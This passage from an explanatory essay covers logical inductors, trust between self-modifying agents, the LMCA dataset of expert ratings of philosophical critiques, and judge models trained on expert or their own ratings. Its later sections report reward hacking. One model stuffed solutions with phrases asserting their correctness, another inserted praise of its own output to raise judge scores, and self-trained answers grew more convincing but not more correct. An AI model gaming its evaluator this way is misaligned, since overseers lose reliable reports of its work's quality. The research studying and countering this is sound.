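E_*n*(𝟙(φ_*n*) · Ind(P_*f*(*n*)(φ_*n*) > *p_n*)) ≳ *p_n* · E_*n*(Ind(P_*f*(*n*)(φ_*n*) > *p_n*))

Here φ_*n* is the *n*th sentence in a list that an efficient program can write out, and *f*(*n*) is a later day. 𝟙(φ_*n*) is 1 if φ_*n* is true and 0 if false. Ind is 1 if the later price is clearly above *p_n*, 0 if it is not above *p_n*, and between 0 and 1 if it is only just above. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The left side corresponds to ticket A and the right side to 0.95 of ticket B.

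The gradual threshold allows exceptions that a sensible reasoner would want. Let φ be "my later price for φ will be below 50 cents". If we assume that the later price will be *exactly* 50 cents, φ is false, and a logical inductor correctly prices it near zero today. If we assume only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the inductor correctly prices φ at about 50 cents today.

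### What the designers had to choose

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a method of this kind, and theirs has 12 of them. It couldn't have had all 17, because no computable method can keep its probabilities consistent in the long run and also have the probability of "every number has this property" approach 1 as more and more numbers turn out to have it. MIRI's *New report* (2014) presents a related result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski. Under plausible assumptions, a computable method whose probabilities approach 1 for true sentences of that form will give a low probability to some true sentences of a more complex form. (The claim that there is always a larger pair of primes differing by 2 has this more complex form.) So the designers, rather than the market, have to determine which kind of mistake is preferable.

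Garrabrant and colleagues also choose the logic. When they work out what a trader's shares might be worth, they consider only assignments of truth values in which "and", "or" and "not" obey the usual truth tables. Priest, who thinks that some sentences are both true and false, would have to value the shares differently, so different traders would count as exploiting the market. The limit on the traders' speed is a choice too. A stricter limit would give a faster method that misses more patterns.

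We can learn even less about the axioms from the prices. Suppose one market receives theorems from Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and another receives theorems from Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If both systems are consistent, we can build a logical inductor for each. The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" approaches $1 in the first market and zero in the second. Each market's prices defer to its own later prices in the same way, and more computation only brings each price closer to its limit. No published theorem will ever show the second market to be wrong, because it too will price "there is no contradiction within a million symbols" at close to $1. The same is true for any length we name, with the market's prices still implying that there is a contradiction in some longer proof.

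A logical inductor's trust in its later prices is therefore like the trust that Salmon's inductive and counter-inductive reasoners have in their own rules. It shows that the later prices come from a process the inductor already accepted when it set the earlier ones.

The guarantees also hold only in the long run. Finitely many mistakes don't violate the criterion, so the market would still be a logical inductor if we set every price to zero for the first million days. There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. If we could compute a deadline by which the price of each theorem must be close to $1, we could determine whether any given sentence is a theorem, which is impossible for systems like Peano arithmetic. The algorithm finds its prices by brute-force search, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They compare logical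 inductors to idealised models of scientific prediction that nobody can run but that have inspired usable methods.

### Trust between decision-makers

The dam program has to make decisions as well as hold beliefs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to tiling for agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability. They cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggests that such agents may be able to trust their successors more easily.

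Demski and colleagues consider agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In one version, the agent starts by choosing a policy that specifies an action for every situation. Demski and colleagues assume that only the agent's outward behaviour affects the results. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without rewriting and so has the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision.

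In the other version, the agent chooses one action at a time, which can go wrong. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, although green twice would be better. Such an agent might want to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues can prove that it won't if they assume it never falls into traps like this, but they admit that its trust in itself then comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They then look for assumptions that would make the agent reason about its decisions more realistically. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

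They also suggest using tiling to test decision theories, since a theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent. Some theories fail this test. For example, someone who considers only what an action will cause from now on may wish they could make a credible threat so that others would keep a contract. But once the contract is broken, carrying out the threat would only harm them, so they won't do it. They would have done better to become a different kind of decision-maker beforehand. The proofs don't restrict what the agent values or the probabilities it starts with, however. A dam program that valued floods and met the same assumptions would have no more reason to rewrite itself than one that prevented them.

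## A machine judge of arguments built from expert ratings

The dam program accepts only proofs, which a computer can check, but most arguments are not proofs. For example, one objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, is that it can require killing one person to save five. No program can verify that this objection succeeds, and philosophers disagree about what would make it succeed.

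In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected nearly a thousand objections to positions in philosophy, politics and AI safety, and rated them by hand. They then had language models rate the same objections and measured how closely the two sets of ratings matched. (A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a huge amount of existing text.) They now call the dataset LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. They hope it will help make AI systems better at questions that neither proof nor experiment can settle, including many about the risks of AI.

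### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

We can't look up whether Connie or Steadman is right about disagreement, so we can't test a model by checking its answer. Cooper and colleagues propose testing its judgment of arguments instead. They think that on philosophical questions people can agree more easily about how good an argument is than about whether its conclusion is true, and more easily still if the argument replies to something specific. They also think that rating one aspect of an argument at a time sometimes helps, and that rating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions.

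Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob raises two objections. The first is that our intuitions about cases like killing one to save five don't depend only on the consequences. The second is that utilitarianism has trouble with infinite amounts of well-being, since adding a happy person to an infinite total doesn't make it larger. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both objections are reasonable if Alice hasn't addressed them. They can also agree that the first is more central, and that the second hardly matters if Alice was discussing only a finite world.

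Cooper and colleagues admit that it is "hard to give a theoretical justification" for these claims about rating, but they offer some evidence. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is suggestive, but people can agree that an argument is important without agreeing that it is good. For example, nearly everyone thinks that Zeno's arguments against motion are important but wrong.

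Like Chisholm's particularists, they start from particular arguments that they feel able to judge. Their main claim could still be false. If raters who disagreed about a conclusion disagreed just as much about the arguments for and against it, rating the arguments would not have helped.

### Seven ratings for each critique

LMCA consists of positions, critiques that try to refute them, and experts' ratings of the critiques from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. One of the positions is an argument that a statement about what ought to be can follow from statements about what is:

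1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Another objects that premise 2 is itself a moral claim, because it supports the conclusion only if it implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. Oesterheld, Cooper and Chi Nguyen, in that order, gave these ratings:

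| Dimension | What the rater estimates | "Premise 1 contains an 'ought'" | "Premise 2 is a moral claim" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
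| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The first critique fails because premise 1 only reports a belief. An anthropologist could report it without any view about whom Bertie should marry. Claude Opus 4, a language model from Anthropic, missed this and gave the critique 0.9 overall.

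The rubric, or set of rating instructions, defines centrality and strength by how much a reader should change their mind. If a position gives two independent reasons for a conclusion, each with a probability of 50%, the conclusion has a probability of 75%. Refuting one reason lowers this to 50%, a fall of a third, so a critique of that reason alone has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only half refutes the reason, its strength is 0.5, and centrality times strength is about 0.17. Raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity and errors to reach the overall rating.

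The rubric also settles some questions on which judges of arguments disagree. If a position has two equally plausible readings and a critique refutes only one, raters must give the critique a very low score. A critique gets no credit for a point that anyone holding the position would obviously have taken into account. Appeals to authority also get no credit, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" has a strength of 0 as an objection to the view that mind and body are distinct, though Connie would want to give it some weight.

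Cooper had rated many critiques under earlier versions of the rubric, so the raters revised their rules while rating, much as people do in reflective equilibrium. They then measured the models against the rubric and their own judgments of particular arguments.

### Scoring a judge

Cooper and colleagues score a judge model, meaning a language model that rates arguments, on pairs of critiques of the same position. The model's loss on a pair is zero if it ranks the critiques in the same order as the human expert, the difference between the expert's two overall ratings if it reverses the order, and half that difference if it ranks them equally. They average the loss over the pairs for each position and then over all positions.

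Suppose that the expert rates three critiques of a position at 0.90 (A), 0.45 (B) and 0.43 (C):

| Model's ranking, best first | A and B | A and C | B and C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| B, C, A | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.307 |

The model receives almost no penalty for confusing B with C, which is sensible because the expert could easily have rated them the other way round on another day.

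In 2025 the best model was OpenAI's GPT-5, with an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Letting models reason at length before answering sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

A second measure compares the ratings themselves, not just their order. It is a weighted average of the differences between two people's ratings, with half the weight on the overall rating. It uses the product of strength and centrality instead of comparing the two separately, because raters who agree about how much damage a critique does often disagree about how much of it comes from each. By this measure, Opus 4's rating of the first critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument is 0.73 away from Cooper's. The overall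 ratings contribute 0.5 × 0.9, the products of strength and centrality 0.2 × 0.9, and the correctness ratings 0.1 × 1.

### Six raters and 52 critiques

The 2025 dataset had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, about half of them written by models. Cooper gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes. To find out how much the ratings depended on the rater, the team randomly chose 52 critiques of 19 positions for several people to rate. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all 52, Lukas Gloor rated 43, and Lukas Finnveden rated 23.

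The raters first rated without seeing each other's ratings, then discussed them for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and some more in writing. They were told to change a rating only for reasons that had to do with the position and the critique, not merely because others disagreed. That is closer to Steadman's rule than to Connie's, and it was a good choice here. If they had all moved towards the average, they would have ended up agreeing whether or not the discussion had uncovered any mistakes.

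By the second measure, the distances from the average of the final ratings were:

| | All 52 critiques | Critiques that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Raters before the discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Raters after the discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

These figures slightly understate the human raters' distances from the average, because each rater's own final ratings are part of it and GPT-5's are not. With four raters, a person's distance from the average of the other three is a third larger than their distance from the average of all four. Correcting for this would raise the raters' final distances on all 52 critiques to at most about 0.09, which is still much lower than GPT-5's. The raters could instead have started out as far from each other as from the model, or stayed as far apart after the discussion as before it.

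Many of the initial differences were slips. Before the discussion, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings, which alone reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Large disagreements most often came from different readings of the text and different views about how much detail a refutation needs. In nearly every case the raters ended up no more than 0.3 apart, though that is a generous limit on a scale from 0 to 1. They also largely agreed about the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion, and the whole approach depends on cases like this.

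Three large disagreements remained:

- Two readings of a text were in competition, and those who held each reading found the other implausible.
- One position was that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compared somebody born without legs with somebody whose government removes their legs at birth, and claimed that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper gave it 0.35 overall, Kastner and Nguyen 0.70, and Oesterheld 0.78.
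- Another position was that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating people. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether anybody who held the position would already have taken this point into account.

The case about legs shows a limit of rating arguments instead of conclusions. The critique appeals to an intuition, so raters have to say whether they share it, and those who do are also more likely to accept the conclusion. Cooper and colleagues found that this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did, but they acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

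### Mistakes that raters share

Four of the six raters were authors of the paper, and models mostly have to match Cooper's ratings. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the team's November 2025 announcement, states that the other people's ratings are meant to validate hers. The other raters agree with her more closely than the models did. On the 209 critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's distance from Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5.

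Whether this agreement is evidence that the ratings are correct depends on what kinds of mistake the raters make. Suppose that a critique deserves the rating *q*. Let *s* be an error that all the raters share because of their similar training and outlook, and let *eᵢ* be the error that only rater *i* makes. Rater *i* then gives the rating

*rᵢ* = *q* + *s* + *eᵢ*

and the difference between two raters is

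*rᵢ* − *rⱼ* = *eᵢ* − *eⱼ*

Comparing raters with each other doesn't reveal an error they all share, because it cancels out. If they all overrated tidy logical objections by 0.2, they could agree perfectly and still be wrong. Averaging their ratings would reduce the individual errors but not the shared one. Discussion can even turn an individual error into a shared one, if somebody argues persuasively for a bad point. Roxanne had the same problem, because if somebody had marked her dipstick by copying her fuel gauge, the two could agree even if the gauge was wrong.

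So the raters' agreement is good evidence against misreadings and careless ratings, because two people working separately would rarely make the same mistake. It is weaker evidence that they judge philosophical arguments well, since people with the same interests and education could easily make the same misjudgment. It is no evidence of good judgment when the rubric dictates the answer. For example, all six raters would give "most philosophers think dualism is false" a strength of 0, but only because the instructions require it.

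People with different training, such as lawyers, theologians or philosophers from another tradition, could rate the same critiques without having seen the rubric. If they gave very different ratings, this would show that some of the original raters' agreement came from what they had in common, though it wouldn't settle who was right.

The models provide a partial check of this kind. When Cooper and colleagues asked them for overall ratings using a simple prompt without examples, newer and more capable models generally came closer to Cooper's ratings, and the resulting ranking of models resembled rankings from unrelated tests. If her ratings were mostly eccentric, it would be surprising for better models to match them more closely without having seen them. But the models have learned from the same philosophical literature as the raters, so they may have picked up the same errors.

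Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she and the best judge models disagreed most. Suppose she had made 20 mistakes and the models agreed with her on ten of them. Reviewing the disagreements could correct only the other ten. Her ratings would become more accurate, but their agreement with the models would rise by more than their accuracy. She reports that seeing the models' ratings helped her little beyond what she gained by rechecking her own work, so this bias was probably small.

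### Comparisons with other human judges

Other researchers have compared judge models with people who had no part in designing the test. Many report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) used 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. Paid online workers had compared 13,952 pairs of these arguments, choosing the better one or calling a tie. To rank the arguments from these choices, the study gives each one a strength *γ*, so that argument *i* beats argument *j* with probability *γᵢ* / (*γᵢ* + *γⱼ*). An argument with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons.

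The best of the 12 models made the same choice as the human in 53% of the comparisons. Always choosing the first argument would have matched the human in 47%. The correlations between the model's scores and the human ones ranged from 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure. The workers may be partly responsible for this weak agreement, but only one of them judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two of them would have agreed. The LMCA raters' work on their 52 critiques is valuable because it lets us measure agreement between raters, though it can't reveal errors that all of them share.

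*Debatable Intelligence (2025)* has a better comparison, because several people had rated each debate speech. The researchers replaced one person at a time with a model and measured the agreement again. Some models agreed with the humans at least as well as the humans agreed with each other. But more advanced models weren't always better judges, and two small Qwen models did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o. Strong judges also tended to give lower scores than the humans did.

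Agreement among several models may not be enough to trust a rating without human judges, because models can agree with each other more than with experts. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech (2026)*, which compared replies to hateful posts, the model OLMo 2 32B had an average kappa of 0.390 with other models and only 0.107 with human experts. When it judged how coherent the replies were, its kappa was 0.764 with one large model and 0.214 with the experts. *DS@GT ARC at Touché (2026)*, a study of machine debates, found that leading judge models often agreed strongly, partly because models from the same family learn from similar text. Accuracy estimates based on this agreement did not reliably match the official scores.

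The researchers could see the error the models shared because they had human judgments to compare against. In principle, a group of human raters could also share an error, and their agreement alone would not reveal it.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026 LMCA had grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, with 2,140 ratings. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an index in which LMCA makes up 60% of the score and two other tests make up 20% each. The researchers developed the index at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, together with Anthropic.

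According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, the index now scores a model on LMCA by taking the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings and multiplying it by 100. A model whose ratings rise and fall exactly with the experts' would score 100, even if its ratings were always half theirs. The team estimates that the best possible judge would score only about 85, because the human ratings contain errors that a good judge wouldn't reproduce.

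This estimate comes from how well the raters agree, so it accounts for individual errors but not shared ones. If all the raters share a bias, a judge without it may score below 85, and a judge with it may score above. A model that scored well above 85 would probably be reproducing the raters' mistakes along with their good judgments.

One of the other two tests, ACCoRD, measures whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model fails if one copy of it gives a probability of 0.3 to "fish feel pain" and another copy gives 0.4 to "fish feel pain and it is wrong to farm them", because two claims can't be more likely to both be true than either one is to be true. The team had models write about 14,000 tests of 18 kinds, but only the 567 that people have checked count towards the index.

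This standard comes from the rules of probability and consistent preference, and doesn't depend on anyone's taste in arguments. We can tell that a model fails it without knowing whether fish feel pain. Cooper and colleagues take inconsistency on a set of questions as a sign that, by default, people can't trust the model's reasoning about those questions. Passing means much less, because a model that assigned a probability of 0.5 to both claims about fish would pass, and so would a consistent counter-inductive reasoner.

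The third test, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, including some about agents who must make choices while dealing with copies of themselves. Epoch AI distinguishes these from another 130 questions that ask which decision theory a model favours, which don't count because they have no objectively correct answers. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Cooper checked the answers. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, got 98% right, so the test has little room to measure further improvement.

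A model that reached the estimated maximum on all three tests would score

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team loosely expected models to start reaching the limit of LMCA about a year later. Other researchers have begun to use the dataset. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its tests of what else changes in a model trained to avoid risks.

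### Training a judge on the ratings

The ratings can also be used to train a model. In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* described an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The experimenters asked it to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, and averaged the digits weighted by the probability it gave each one. A 60% probability of 7 and a 40% probability of 8, for example, counted as a rating of 7.4. This takes less compute than having the model write out its reasoning several times and averaging the results. It also let them train the model on the experts' ratings alone, without needing experts to write out example reasoning for it to copy.

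They trained the model to cluster its probabilities around the expert's rating. Training it only to get the average right would have let it match a rating of 4.5 by giving 50% to 0 and 50% to 9. They split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways and ran the experiment on each split.

The trained model did better than the original on the test critiques all five times. It closed about half of the gap between the original and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. Most of the improvement came from bad critiques that the original model had overrated. In one test set the figures were:

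| Critiques that the expert rated at 0.1 or less | Number | Average rating before training | Rated at least 0.9 before training | Rated at least 0.9 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model may have overrated bad arguments because they were written fluently and confidently. But the dataset may exaggerate this problem. When the LMCA team chose critiques written by models, they looked for ones that judge models disagreed about or rated highly, so a judge was more likely than usual to overrate the bad ones.

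The model could also have improved just by learning to recognise who wrote a critique. The 2025 paper had warned that model-written critiques in LMCA are mostly weak, while the long ones its authors wrote are almost always strong. To test whether the model was relying on this difference, the experimenters had the critiques reworded, and the trained model kept its advantage. This suggests that it had not just memorised the wording, though it may still be using superficial clues that survive rewording, such as the type of objection.

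Translation into Mandarin gave a less clear result, with the trained model doing worse than the original in two of the five cases. The experimenters suspected that they had stopped too early, since the model had gone through the training set only three times. In one of the five cases they tried again with twelve passes, using 262 critiques instead of 343. The ranking losses were:

| | Original model | Three passes | Twelve passes |
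|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The model had never seen the expert's ratings of the test critiques, so the training could have failed to help. But the same rater's habits affect both the training and test ratings. If Cooper undervalues appeals to intuition, as the other raters might say about the case of the missing legs, the model can learn to undervalue them too, which will improve its test score.

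### Writing for the judge

The experimenters eventually want to use such a judge to train models to write better arguments. They expect "reward hacking" to be a major problem, where the model learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. The tests so far provide little evidence about this, because nobody wrote the test critiques to fool this judge.

Even rare errors matter once a writer can search for them. Suppose a judge overrates one bad critique in 100. If a writer produces 500 bad critiques and submits the one with the highest rating, the probability that the judge overrates at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

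*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models (2026)* suggests that how an argument is written can matter a lot to judge models. In the study, four models argued 15 legal disputes that had divided real appeal judges, and other models decided who should win. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so if the quality of the advocates had made no difference, each would have won about half the time. Against the weakest advocate, the strongest won between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on the judge model.

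That could be a good sign, since a judge ought to respond to better arguments. To test whether the strong advocates were winning because they thought of better points, the researchers repeated the experiment after giving every advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case. If so, the summary should have helped the weak advocates catch up. It changed little for most judges, so how the advocates presented their points probably mattered more than which points they made. This doesn't settle whether the judges were responding to clear reasoning or to style.

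To catch a writer that exploits the judge, people would have to rate some of its new arguments without seeing the judge's ratings. They could then add the ones the judge misrated to the training set. The LMCA team already does something similar when it adds bad critiques that the best judges have overrated. This works only if the human raters notice that the critiques are bad. If a bad critique fooled Cooper as well, it would enter the dataset with a high rating, and the next judge would learn to overrate similar ones.

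## Language models trained on their own judgments

The judge trained on LMCA learned from human ratings, which take experts a long time to produce. A model can rate answers much faster, so researchers have tried using a model's own ratings to train it. If this works, a model's writing and judgment could improve together with hardly any human help. But this might amount to testing the model's judgment only against itself, the way Roxanne tested her fuel gauge only against its own readings.

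### Rating one's own answers, then one's own ratings

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of scoring an answer. A model had written the scoring examples, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers as human raters had. Each round of self-training then went as follows:

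1. The model writes four answers to a new request.
2. It scores each answer out of 5 using a fixed rubric. It does this three times and averages the scores.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair.
4. Training on thousands of such pairs makes the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring ones.
5. The updated model writes and scores the answers for the next round.

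They ran two such rounds. For the final scoring, GPT-4 compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 requests. It chose the model's answers 9.9% of the time before the first round, 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second.

The model's agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%. This is evidence from outside the loop that its judgment improved, but training on scoring examples filtered by human rankings had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The answers more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to favour long answers, so GPT-4 may have partly rewarded length. Three of the researchers compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them, and also preferred the later models. The gains were smallest in mathematics and reasoning.

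*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a step in which the model judges its own judgments. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored each answer 11 times with written reasons. For the answers whose scores varied most, it then compared pairs of these judgments and chose the more accurate one. Training on these choices was meant to make it a better judge, though only the first two of the four rounds included this training. With GPT-4 again doing the scoring, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% without the extra step.

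The extra step soon became biased toward higher scores. The model initially preferred the judgment with the higher score in 63% of comparisons, but after one round this rose to 98%. The average score it gave also rose, from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Better writing can't explain that increase, because the researchers measured it on answers from the original model. The model's agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement didn't last.

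### Other ways to judge a judgment

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys methods for having models assess judgments. In some, a panel of models assesses each judgment by voting, averaging scores or discussing the case, and discards those that score below a threshold. In others, a model writes several judgments of the same answer and learns from the better ones. It can identify these by comparing their scores with known correct ones, asking a meta-judge, or taking the most common score. A meta-judge can also pick one judgment from a pool or combine them into a new one.

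One panel method improved precision, the share of accepted judgments that were correct, by more than 15% on a test with known answers, though the study used only 350 judgments. Larger panels also made judges less sensitive to the order in which they saw the answers. But Silva and colleagues conclude that stacking models as judges has limited value, because the models share biases and meta-judging "mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth".

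A second model can also grade reasoning that has no reference answer. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-4o-mini argue about student essays, one pointing out strengths and the other weaknesses. GPT-5-mini graded each argument on whether it followed instructions, supported its claims and cited the essay. On one set of essays, these grades correlated with the probabilities the debaters had assigned to their own words as they wrote them, at 0.38 for the supportive debater and 0.21 for the critic.

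These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers tried many measures of confidence and reported the best one for each case. The correlations also don't show whether the grades are right, since they only compare one model's grades with another's confidence. The same team's *The Confident Liar* (2026) proposes extending the comparison to mathematics and factual questions, where the final answers can be checked.

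### Preferring one's own answers

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) distinguishes these possibilities by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with independent judgments of the same answers.

Whether a model appears to favour its own answers depends on how this is measured. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, the GPT model Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers because it was even stricter with the others. A large Qwen model inflated its own scores but ranked its answers above only 30.2% of competing answers, because its answers were much worse. When the study compared each answer's rank across judges, every judge favoured its own answers to some degree.

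Other studies found that self-preference varies by judge and task. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above those of other judges. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little self-preference when the task was to find a short answer in a given text, perhaps because there is less room for taste.

In a self-rewarding loop, the model writes all the candidate answers, so a preference for its own answers over other models' can't directly distort the loop, but the cause of that preference could. If a judge favours text that seems familiar, it will favour the most typical of its own answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme case, in which an answer's reward is just the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Training then makes likely answers even likelier, whether or not they are true.

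### Loops with and without true answers

Researchers can test whether a training loop improves judgment by running it on problems whose known answers are hidden from the judge. Zhou (2026) did this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* with Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model answered without first reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low, and then trained on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

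In terms of the likelihood ratio from Roxanne's dipstick test, the judge's approval became nearly worthless. The last two columns follow from Zhou's figures:

| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the answer shown, before training | 96% | 65% | 1.5 | 28% |
| Judging the answer shown, after training | 97% | 91% | 1.07 | 21% |
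| Solving the problem first, after training | 97% | 1% | 97 | 96% |

A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the later wrong answers, so the answers themselves had become more convincing, and the judge hadn't simply become more lenient. Models from other companies accepted more of them too. Even when three different models all had to approve an answer, they let through 55% of the wrong ones, up from 44%. In a control run that rewarded answers for being true rather than for getting the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's pass rate didn't inflate.

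As the last row shows, the judge could have done much better. It could solve 93% of the problems itself, but it was less accurate when it saw a proposed answer. Telling it to recompute the answer didn't help much, but making it write down its own answer before comparing the two did, even when it could see the proposed answer. When Zhou trained the model using verdicts from a judge that solved each problem first as the reward, the judge stopped accepting wrong answers, but the model's accuracy at mathematics still hardly changed.

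Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had more success at first. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote full solutions to GSM8K problems. Its reward increased with the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reply to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in a second run where the reward was based on the true answers. Some of the gain may have come from learning the required format, since the scorer counted only answers in a marked box.

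When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented it, and accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw the true answer for 10%.

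*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how computer environments respond to actions. The model inserted praise of its own output to get higher scores from the judge, so *Qwen-AgentWorld* based part of the reward on fixed rules that praise couldn't influence.

### Letting the majority decide

A training loop can also run without a judge. The model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the most common answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this and related methods sharpen the preferences a model already has.

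Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 40% of the time and another 35% of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of the more common answer. After four rounds it gives that answer 91% of the time and the other only 5%. If the common answer was right, accuracy has more than doubled. If the other was right, the model has almost stopped giving it. (These numbers are invented.)

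He et al. found that performance rose and then fell with every method they tested for training a model on its own judgments. When the decline began depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched the truth. Training on small sets of questions was safer and could help even when the majority answer was wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting was a successful substitute for true answers only in models specialised in mathematics.

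*Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects figures from several such experiments. In one, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising. Methods that stabilise training without outside information delayed such collapses but couldn't correct a majority that was consistently wrong. Requiring the majority answer to pass Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, worked as well on average as using the true answers.

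### Three explanations of a gain

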